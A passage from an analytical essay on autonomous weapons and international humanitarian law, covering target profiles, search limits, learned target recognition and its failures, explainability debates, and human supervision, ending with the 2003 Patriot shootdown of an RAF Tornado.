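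A weapon with a time limit can also be launched on old information. Suppose a commander studies the valley road at dawn and launches a munition at noon with a 30-minute search limit. The commander's information about traffic is then six hours old. The ICRC has argued that the assessment of an attack must be reasonably close in time to the strike, and that any planning assumptions must still hold when the strike takes place. A half-hour limit meets these conditions only if someone has looked at the road recently. The protection it gives also depends on the time of day, because a half-hour search at the end of the school day is likely to encounter more civilians than one at midnight.

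Limiting the number of strikes helps most when errors come in groups. With the convoys of identical lorries, a cap of one strike would have stopped the drone after the first lorry and saved the other four. With independent encounters over 30 minutes, the cap lowers the chance of hitting a lorry only from 22% to about 20%, because the drone sometimes finds a tank first and uses its one strike on that. A cap on each weapon also does not limit the total number of strikes when an army launches many weapons. Twenty drones over twenty similar roads, each with a cap of one strike and a limit of 30 minutes, would hit about four lorries.

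Any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, as Article 36 concedes, but states have agreed on numbers before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. The user also has to consider the size and effects of each explosion everywhere a strike might happen. A warhead that throws fragments over a wide area can kill people in the next three cars, while a munition that fires a single slug of metal into an engine may not.

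### Objects that are military by nature

A commander can also restrict what the weapon looks for. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Under humanitarian law, other things can become lawful targets because of their location, purpose or use, such as a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross or a hotel where troops are staying. In each case the object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

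But these circumstances can end while the weapon is searching. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus has the same shape, weight and engine heat in both cases, so a target profile that fitted it when it was a lawful target still fits it afterwards, and the weapon's sensors may not detect the change. A tank's role is much more stable, so a commander can more reasonably assume at launch that any enemy tank will still be a lawful target an hour later.

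Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It contrasts this with a weapon that targets utility trucks the enemy has taken over, because similar trucks may be carrying fleeing civilians.

Suppose the drone in the invented example now searches for 5 enemy lorries of a common commercial model, and 100 of the 500 civilian lorries are the same model. If the profile matches 95% of lorries of that model, regardless of who is driving, and no other vehicles, the drone would on average match 4.75 enemy lorries and 95 civilian ones. Fewer than 5% of its matches would be correct. A sharper camera would only help it identify the model more reliably, but whether a lorry is a lawful target or a protected vehicle depends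 on who is using it.

Many armed groups have hardly any tanks and fight from pick-up trucks, so weapons limited to targets such as tanks would be far less useful against them than against a conventional army. The pick-ups would remain lawful targets while fighters used them, but a person would have to pick out each one. That seems acceptable, because a target profile that included pick-ups would easily take in civilian vehicles. The restriction would also fit how militaries mostly use these weapons now, though the ICRC has failed to get it into some drafts of the proposed rules.

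Restricting the target type does not prevent every unwanted strike. Lorries can still match a tank profile by mistake, as 1% of them did in the example, and friendly tanks may match it too. A correctly identified enemy tank may also be parked against the wall of a clinic, and the user would have rejected that strike if asked.

Some people have proposed a second profile for cases like the clinic, so that the weapon would attack a tank unless it also detected something protected nearby, such as an ambulance. Article 36 is sceptical because an ambulance may be an ordinary van with a muddy emblem, and most civilians carry no emblem. The law presumes that people and normally civilian objects are protected in case of doubt, but a weapon with a list of protected things treats anything not on the list as unprotected. Soldiers who learned that a red cross stopped attacks might paint it on their own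 vehicles. The added feature might also lead a commander to use the weapon in busier places, causing more harm overall.

That last worry depends on how people behave, and a modest version of the idea seems sound. Article 36 accepts that it might be useful for a ship's missile defence to stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since there are few objects to identify and a crew is watching. It suggests that users should not count on such features when they estimate civilian harm. Users would then have no reason to attempt a riskier attack because of the feature, and it would still save lives when it worked. Boulanin and colleagues mention the simpler measure of marking schools and hospitals on the weapon's map as places it may not strike. The weapon would not need to recognise these buildings, but the markings cannot protect people who move.

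### Keeping civilians out and shutting weapons down

Removing civilian traffic has the largest effect in the table, because it cuts the number of lorries hit without sparing any tanks. A force can declare an exclusion zone at sea or in the air and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, it can put up fences and signs. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines require some minefields to have a marked perimeter, a fence or other barrier, and monitoring by soldiers.

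Boulanin and colleagues conclude that on land, fences and warning signs ultimately failed to reduce the risk that mines posed to civilians. Fences fall down, and the soldiers who monitor them may have to flee. Mines are an extreme case because they can stay active for years, so a two-hour closure of a mountain road might work much better than a fence round a minefield. But people fleeing fighting elsewhere are the most likely to miss a warning, and residents of a city may have nowhere to go.

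Maya Brehm, in a 2019 policy note for Article 36, raised a different objection, that an army that has ordered everyone out of a zone may start to treat anyone still inside as a target. People would in effect have to prove that they were civilians, whereas the law puts the burden on the attacker to establish that they are not. Exclusion can still be useful, but Brehm's objection means that announcing it is no substitute for checking that people have left.

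A shutdown mechanism can destroy or disable a munition that exceeds its time limit, leaves its area or malfunctions. As early as 1907, states agreed rules requiring certain sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. For weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon.

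A self-deactivation mechanism does not prevent a false match that occurs before it operates. It also responds only to conditions its designers anticipated, and a queue of cars at a checkpoint will probably not be one of them. In the ICRC's view, such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions. The law might require the attacker to use a different weapon, one that lets a person intervene before the strike, if doing so is feasible.

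### Profiles of people

Designers could write a profile for people as well as for vehicles. Sensors can detect a body's outline, heat or movement. But whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone depends on the person's status and conduct, which are much harder to measure. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers are protected once they have clearly surrendered or are defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

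States do not agree on a signal for surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Designers could program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but many people who want to surrender will not have one.

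Wounded soldiers behave in equally varied ways. One may lie still, thrash in pain or stumble towards enemy lines in search of a doctor. A healthy soldier may also lie still, in ambush. Someone can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, so even keeping the search very short offers limited help. If an army sent a large swarm of such weapons against a position, they might go on striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. The ICRC warns that this could amount to denying quarter, the illegal practice of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

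A civilian's protection from attack can depend on their reasons for acting. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief plans to sell them for personal gain, the theft is not participation in the war and the thief remains protected. A thief who takes them to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. A sensor would record the same actions in both cases. Detecting a gun would not establish whether someone is a lawful target either, and Brehm argues that adding data on clothing, gestures, height and location would still not be enough.

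These cases are more like the commercial lorries than the 1% error. A wounded soldier in enemy uniform fits the profile of a soldier in that uniform almost perfectly, so better recognition of uniforms would not help. Limiting the area and keeping civilians out would not solve the problem either. Article 36 considered a rule that would allow weapons to target people where civilians had been kept out, and judged it significantly weaker than a ban, partly because wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there.

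Human soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, sometimes deliberately. A machine that feels neither fear nor anger might avoid some of those killings, but only if it could recognise a surrender, and the examples above suggest that it often could not. A soldier can also shout an order, wait for an answer or choose to spare someone they could lawfully kill. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people are likely to need a human supervisor, or direct human control of each strike, in all circumstances. They accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few narrow settings.

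At the time of the study, someone in a control room decided whether to fire robotic sentry guns that could detect and track a person. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and argues that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons.

A ban on target profiles of people would still leave people at risk, because weapons could target tanks, and most tanks have a crew. Article 36 separates its objection to profiles meant to identify people from the question of harm to people inside or near a target. This is reasonable, since a crewed tank in battle is usually a lawful target and its outline identifies it fairly well. But a munition that searches for a tank's shape and hot engine would still strike the tank if its crew had climbed out to surrender and were standing beside it with their hands up.

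## Learned target recognition and triggers that cannot be fully stated

An anti-personnel mine with a 10-kilogram pressure fuse goes off when at least that much weight presses on it. A soldier who doesn't know how the mine works inside can still use this rule to work out whether a hen, a dropped rucksack or a child would set it off. Software that recognises tanks in images also follows a fixed rule, but the rule consists of millions of numbers. Nobody knows how to turn those numbers into a sentence that would tell an officer how a munition using the software will respond to a combine harvester.

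### From labelled images to a strike

Developers usually build such software around a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. They begin by collecting images and labelling each one, for example as "tank" or "not a tank". A computer represents each image as a grid of brightness values, which the network multiplies and adds in many layers to produce a score between 0 and 1.

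The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the label, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After many passes through the images, most tanks score close to 1 and most other things close to 0, although nobody has written down what a tank looks like.

The developers then choose a threshold t, and the weapon strikes when f(x, w) ≥ t, where x is an image, w is the network's weights and f(x, w) is the score the network calculates. If t is 0.9, an image that scores 0.91 triggers a strike and one that scores 0.89 does not. The target profile is the set of all images that score at least t, so raising the threshold makes the profile stricter. A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean a 91% chance that the object is a tank, and a network can give a high score to something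 quite unlike its training images.

Developers can measure a network's error rate on labelled images kept out of training, but they cannot list everything that would trigger a strike. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests networks on radar images, some of which are 128 by 128 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels per pixel. That allows 256¹⁶³⁸⁴ different images, a number with more than 39,000 digits, while the standard test set contains 29,284. Nearly all the possible images are noise that no radar would produce, but the realistic ones, covering every vehicle from every side in all weathers and surroundings, are still far too many to check.

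Nobody could list every object heavy enough to set off a mine with a 10-kilogram trigger, but anyone can judge whether an object they have in mind weighs more than that. A neural network can classify only an image that already exists, and an officer launching a munition does not have the image it will record forty minutes later. Inspecting the network's parameters would not help, because there are millions of them and a person cannot expect to find one that stands for a turret or a gun barrel. The infrared detectors tested in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) had between 3.2 million and 43.7 million parameters.

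### Recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

Training rewards anything that reduces errors on the training images. If all the tanks in those images were on mud and all the lorries were on asphalt, a network could score very well by recognising mud.

Something similar happens with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as their main benchmark for more than 25 years. Modern networks name the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Researchers had noticed the problem in MSTAR by 2005. ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, but the background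 alone was still enough to name the vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing.

These scores show that the background contains enough information to identify many of the vehicles, but Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so the scores do not measure how much a network relies on the background when the vehicle is also visible. Testing a network in new surroundings gives better evidence of that reliance. Shaya trained networks on images from two plain landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland.

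| What the images showed | Accuracy in the training surroundings | Accuracy in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and background | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new surroundings, the network was 8 points more accurate without the background, so the background had been causing some of its errors. Accuracy on the vehicle-only images still fell by about 64 points, so the background explains only part of the loss. The square that Shaya left visible around each vehicle included some nearby ground, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

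The 22.8% measures how often the network picked the right one of 40 models, not how accurate a weapon would be. A weapon that confused two kinds of car would not necessarily hit either, and an army would presumably collect images from more than two landscapes. The 96.8% is more worrying, because a buyer who saw only that figure would have had no warning of the fall to 22.8%.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network first trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Its training on about 180,000 radar images does not seem to have taught it to attend to vehicles, since it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network when the vehicle was missing and only 16.8% in new surroundings. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a newer model, acknowledges that its results do not yet establish robustness to other sensors, resolutions or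 geometric distortion.

### Unfamiliar angles and unfamiliar vehicles

A radar image also changes with the radar's downward angle. Networks that Shaya trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, though it might with far more data.

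In a further experiment, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on another 10 types only at 15. When tested at 60 degrees, the networks recognised the 10 types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of the images of those 10 types as one of the other 30, apparently because they had learned to associate the steep view with those 30. They named the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user who tested only those types might have thought the system worked reasonably well.

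An army could easily create the same imbalance by collecting thousands of images of enemy armour from every angle and hardly any of the farm machinery in the district it is about to attack. Shaya describes the misidentifications as confident, but the published results report only the labels the networks assigned, not their confidence scores. A high confidence threshold might therefore have stopped some of the errors from becoming strikes.

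Accuracy lost to an unfamiliar viewing angle is easier to manage than accuracy lost to unfamiliar surroundings. A weapon can usually measure its own viewing angle, but no instrument comparably measures how much a village differs from the training landscapes. Shaya suggests comparing the angle with those in the training images for each vehicle type and referring the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. A munition without a supervisor could hold fire instead.

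### Infrared and aerial detectors

Lenhard and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, studied software that detects small drones in infrared images, a task that matters for base defense. They trained several sizes of two widely used detectors on three public datasets. The largest dataset has about 238,000 frames from 220 recordings, made by day and night and in different seasons. Even the best combination missed more than 40% of the drones. It missed more when the drones were very small, when they flew in front of cluttered urban backgrounds, and during thermal crossover, when an object and its background look equally warm.

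The detectors' usual error here was missing a target, but the danger to lorries comes from false matches. They also examined one frame at a time. A system that follows objects through a video might keep tracking a drone that disappears for a few frames, though it would have to detect the drone first.

The choice of training data affected the results more than the age or size of the detector. A detector could also perform well when moved from one collection to another but badly in the reverse direction. Lenhard and colleagues warn about cues unrelated to drones, such as the time and heading that some cameras print on the picture. A detector may learn to rely on this text and then behave differently with a camera that leaves it out.

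*SULAND v2* (2026) reports a similar problem with software that spots landmines from drones and ground robots. The detectors that did best in familiar surroundings were not always the best in new ones, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. An army that chose the winner of a single trial could therefore buy the wrong system for the place where it intends to fight.

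Researchers often cannot say why accuracy falls. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), existing collections of aerial images do not let them separate the possible causes, because a new region may differ in buildings, vegetation and light at once. Some researchers change one thing at a time by adding simulated bad conditions to clear pictures, though developers can simulate only the conditions they have thought of. *AegisBench* (2026) uses this method to test software that searches for people after disasters. It reports the share of previously detected people that a detector then misses, so a fall from 80 people found to 60 would count as a loss of 25%.

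*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the software to improve its test results, they may make it perform worse in the tropics without noticing. UNIDIR (2021) used "known unknowns" to describe failures that are certain to occur in autonomous systems but that nobody can specify in advance.

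### Consistency in more capable models

The networks in these studies are small compared with the general-purpose AI models that have recently solved famous problems in mathematics, and more capable models may well perform better on unfamiliar scenes. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of how reliably such models answer simple questions. The test has 544 questions that use text and images, and one asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

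This test requires a model to solve each problem, and slight variations of it, every time, whereas many tests require it to solve a problem only once. Google says leading models improved significantly on the test in six months, but the company has also invited people to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. The test has nothing to do with weapons, and a cheap munition probably could not carry a model of that size.

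A weapon may examine the same object many times, so the distinction between single and repeated success still applies. Suppose a circling munition records 20 images of a bus, and each has a 1% chance of matching the target profile. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The true figure would probably be lower, because successive images of one bus look alike and tend to give the same result. Designers can also require several matches in a row before a strike, but that gives little protection if the bus looks like a target from every side.

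### Deception, updates and many weapons at once

An enemy can deliberately search for inputs that recognition software gets wrong. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, includes jamming and adversarial perturbations among the things a robust system must withstand. Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input designed to produce a wrong answer, and they may look meaningless or be invisible to a person. A commander can imagine how a decoy tank might affect a weapon because it resembles a tank, but nobody can anticipate every meaningless pattern. The error rate in ordinary trials is also a poor guide to how often an enemy could fool the software, because an opponent who finds the one image in a thousand that works can use it repeatedly.

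A software update can make what users have learned from experience out of date. Suppose the old version of a network makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 test images and a new version makes 15. The new version is better on average, but 10 of its 15 mistakes may be on images the old version got right. Soldiers who had learned to keep the weapon away from fire engines might not know that it now tends to misidentify cement mixers. Performance can also decline without an update, as new vehicles appear on the roads or the seasons change, a problem Simmons-Edler and colleagues call drift.

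Some systems could keep learning during use. Their weights, and therefore their target profiles, would change after the commander had approved them, so no earlier test would fully describe the weapon that strikes. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people make too much of opacity, but even he excludes such systems from his argument because they can be unpredictable in a much deeper way.

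Using many weapons together creates situations that do not occur when developers test one at a time. One munition's strike may start a fire whose smoke and heat change what the next munition's sensor records. If weapons share detections and one mistakes a bus for a target, several may attack it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an armed border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side had a similar system, the two could start exchanging fire without an order from either commander.

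### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, discusses two qualities that people expect of military AI, predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can grasp why it behaves as it does. It may have one quality without the other.

A ship's missile defence might use a neural network to classify radar tracks. If it has fired at every incoming missile and at nothing else in thousands of varied trials at sea, the crew can predict what it will do, although nobody can explain how its weights separate a missile from a flock of gulls. A munition that strikes the hottest object in view would follow a simple rule, but over a town with burning buildings, running engines and a bakery, no one could predict which object will be the hottest in ten minutes.

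Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a tunnel network. The drone may be highly reliable, but its operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into a tunnel, and of the simplest computer program. In his view, people should ask whether they can predict what a system will do given a particular input.

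To predict a strike, the user has to know how the weapon responds to each kind of object and roughly which objects it will meet. With a munition that attacks the hottest object it detects, the user knows the first but not the second, and a smaller search area or a shorter search might fix that. Those limits help much less with a neural network whose response to a combine harvester is unknown, unless the user can be sure that there are no harvesters in the area.

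Understanding also affects how far a prediction can be trusted in a new place. A test score predicts performance elsewhere only if the new place resembles the old one in the features the network relies on, and a person who doesn't know those features can't tell whether it does. Shaya's network was highly predictable on sandstone. Someone who knew that it relied partly on the ground would have expected trouble in a factory yard, which its score alone gave no reason to expect. In an Article 36 podcast, Moyes and his host similarly treat sufficient understanding as a condition of predictability.

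### What explanation methods show and leave out

One common method for explaining an opaque network's output is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. Heatmaps can expose serious faults. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network was 97.6% accurate on the MSTAR vehicles, but heatmaps showed that it relied on the surrounding ground for six of the ten types.

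A heatmap shows which pixels were important to a network's answer, but not how the network used them. Wood describes an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps were made for the same picture of a dog. One marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, yet they looked remarkably similar. A supervisor who saw a bright patch over a vehicle's hull might think that the software had recognised a tank, when the same patch could have accompanied almost any answer.

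Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short decision tree that imitates the network's outputs. A person can read the tree's rules, such as one that classifies an object as a tank if it is longer than six metres and has a hot rear end. But Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that surrogates are only approximations and that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". A tree that agrees with the network on 97 images out of 100 mispredicts the network's output on the other three, which may include an image of a school bus.

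Shaya's method of hiding the vehicle or the background is cruder but in some ways more informative, because it measures how accuracy changes across thousands of images. It requires only two extra training runs. None of these methods gives a complete list of what will trigger a strike. A heatmap also applies to a single image, which does not exist until the weapon's sensor records it, so if nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody will see the heatmap before the explosion.

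### Whether users need explanations

Wood uses that last point to argue against overrating explainability. He notes that the ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to these weapons. In 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. Wood replies that most autonomous weapons now in use, such as missiles that home in on radar transmissions, contain no AI or only simple AI, so there is nothing opaque to explain. Users need to know when such a weapon works and when it doesn't, and they can learn this without being engineers.

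Wood thinks explanations of opaque systems are valuable mainly to the people who design and repair those systems. A full list of factors that might affect a future strike would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out important factors. Supervisors have little time to read explanations in combat. Explanations could even make matters worse if commanders came to think that anyone could run a system that provided them, or treated explainability as a mere formality before deployment.

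Wood would rather people work with a particular system until they know its habits, as a handler knows a dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including a search for food that Buddy knows is there. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better in general but predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood does. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view of where trust should begin.

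The comparison with dogs works best for reusable machines. A crew that trains with the same ship defence system for two years may get to know it very well. Most loitering munitions fly once and explode, so familiarity has to come from simulators or from other copies of the same type. It helps that copies of software behave more alike than dogs do. But a dog handler usually works close to the animal and can call it back, and a dog does not change as abruptly as a weapon whose software is updated every few months.

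Wood is most convincing about mines, close-in defences and anti-radar missiles, for which a heatmap would be useless. Users of these weapons still need to understand the trigger, but they can learn it from a short description and some training. The ICRC's concern applies much better to a munition with a learned target profile that searches a populated area unlike the places where it was tested. Its past performance may not carry over, and the user has no rule for predicting what it will do instead.

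Opaque systems that operate where few mistakes are possible fall between these cases. Wood cites AI pilots that beat humans in simulated dogfights, and argues that targeting mistakes are much less likely in such combat. That seems right for a close fight between fighter jets, but not for air combat in general. Wood also discusses the American warship Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. He blames poor teamwork between the crew and their equipment, and says that explainable software would not have addressed the cause. The case supports him on that point, but it also shows that civilians can be present where a crew expects only military aircraft.

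Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their weapons to avoid false matches even if that means missing some targets, but a commander under pressure may do neither. Explanations are also useful for more than prediction. Article 36 points out that civil law in some places already requires explanations for people harmed by automated decisions. If a munition destroys a family's car, the family has a reason to ask why, even if the weapon performs well on average.

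### How much understanding would be enough

In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Moyes proposed prohibiting weapons too complex for people to control meaningfully. His first example was a weapon with a machine-learned target profile whose commanders do not know which characteristics will actually trigger a strike, and so cannot assess what might cause false matches. His second was a weapon whose target profile changes after activation without a human commander's approval.

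Read strictly, the first part could rule out almost every neural network, since no commander knows the exact conditions under which a network's score will exceed its threshold. Article 36 (2024) is more flexible in a later submission to the UN Secretary-General, which asks for a rule that users must sufficiently understand a weapon, including the conditions that would trigger it, and for a ban on weapons that users cannot understand this well. Whether a learned profile of an enemy tank passes would depend on how the software works and what its output does. Current missile defences would pass, because their users know what sets them off and can control where and for how long they operate.

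It is hard to say what "sufficiently" requires. Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. That demand would be excessive and useless, because someone who knew every connection still could not predict how the network would respond to a harvester. Knowing only that the weapon is meant for tanks is far too little, because that describes what the designers intended rather than what triggers the weapon.

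A reasonable standard would require commanders to know enough about the weapon to decide on a planned attack. They should be able to say which objects likely to be present at that place and time could trigger a strike, including objects that are not intended targets. They should also know under which conditions the test results stop applying and what the weapon does when it detects something unfamiliar. This requires evidence from places similar to the attack site, though not inspection of the model's weights.

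An army could check whether its commanders meet such a standard. It could show them recordings of twenty kinds of object common on the valley road, including a combine harvester and a bus with a hot engine, and ask which would trigger the munition. It could then run the recordings through the munition's software and compare the results with the commanders' answers. A commander who is often wrong does not understand the munition well enough to use it there, even if the software classified most of the objects correctly. Measuring the munition's reliability would take far more than twenty recordings.

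By this standard, the same munition might pass in a desert where an army has tested it thoroughly and fail in a farming district a hundred kilometres away. In most cases, a duty on users would therefore matter more than a ban on particular weapons. A ban fits best where no preparation would help, as with a weapon that changes its own target profile after launch. Banning all learned profiles would be easier to enforce, though it could push armies towards heat profiles, which anyone can understand but which match far more civilian vehicles, such as buses.

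Critics can fairly object that each army would judge for itself whether its commanders understood a weapon well enough. Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified, partly because details of how a system works could help an enemy interfere with it, so outsiders would seldom see the evidence. An army that badly wanted a weapon could call almost any briefing sufficient. Clearer wording might reduce this problem, for instance by requiring a written list of each weapon's known false matches and untested conditions, which investigators could later compare with what the weapon hit. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the separate legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

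## People who supervise a weapon and can stop it

Someone who watches a munition while it searches, and can call off its attack, might catch a mistake that its user did not foresee. Over the valley road, that person would see that the hot shape was a combine harvester and press a button to stop the attack. Apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons now in service have a supervisor who can intervene. How much protection this gives depends on what the supervisor can see and do in the moments before a strike.

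### Information, time, a link and authority

A supervisor can prevent a wrong strike only if they know what the weapon is about to hit, have time to judge whether it should, and have the authority to order it to stop. That order also has to reach the weapon.

A screen that shows only the software's conclusion does little to help a supervisor check it. If a red square labelled "tank" appears on a map, the supervisor learns that something matched the target profile, but not whether it is a tank. For that, the supervisor needs evidence the software did not use, such as a scout's report or a list of friendly vehicles in the area.

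A supervisor can run out of time to stop a weapon because events move fast or because there is too much for one person to watch. Suppose one supervisor watches 20 drones, each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and a proper check takes 40 seconds. Every ten minutes, the supervisor would have 800 seconds of checks to do in 600 seconds, and would have to skip some or rush them.

Hills and jamming can cut a radio link, and even a working link causes delay. If video arrives two seconds late and the order to stop takes another second to reach the weapon, a supervisor watching a ten-second dive has at most seven seconds to decide. Supervisors can stop some weapons after launch, but not a shell. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that operators of Patriot, an American air-defence system, can abort a missile in flight.

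People with the authority to stop a weapon can't use it in time if they learn of the danger too late. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's inquiry called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment.

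### Fifteen seconds to stop a missile

An invented example shows how little time a supervisor may have. A ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying straight at the ship at 1 km per second, so it will hit in 15 seconds. The crew wants to destroy it at least 2 km away, to keep the debris off the ship.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile at 15 km | – | 15 |
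| Safety margin of 2 km | 2 | 13 |
| Interceptor launches and flies to the missile | 4 | 9 |
| Radar confirms the track and software classifies it | 3 | 6 |
| Alert appears on the screen | 1 | 5 |
| Sailor notices the alert and reads it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sailor presses a button | 1 | 1.5 |

That leaves the sailor a second and a half to think, which is too little time to ask anyone whether a friendly aircraft is due. If the radar could detect the missile at 30 km instead of 15 km, the sailor would have 15 more seconds to think, because the other steps would take no longer. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would take five minutes to cover 15 km, which would give the same sailor time for several radio calls.

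If an operator doesn't decide in time, the weapon's design determines whether it fires. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates may let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

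He objects to using Patriot's automatic mode where it does not belong. The mode's engagement rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in much more crowded airspace, where it is far easier to mistake one object for another.

### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly.

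The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so could have been aimed at the battery's own radar. The computer based this on the Tornado's flight profile and its lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

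The Patriot crew's screen showed an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen got no cockpit warning of it. Ground crew had found the encrypted IFF working before take-off. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

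The crew's check added little because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of the missing IFF reply. When the crew asked again and got no reply, they were mostly counting the same evidence twice. They needed a different source, such as a wider picture of friendly flights, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon picked its own targets.

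The crew had about one minute according to the RAF summary, but less than 10 seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer classified it. A quick call to the neighbouring battery might have been possible in one minute, but almost certainly not in 10 seconds.

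The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. This is a weak argument for a compulsory pause before firing, because a pause could have killed the crew if the aircraft had really been a missile. Tighter criteria would have protected the Tornado without requiring the crew to take that risk.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general types of threat but included little on false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

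### The F/A-18 shot down near Karbala

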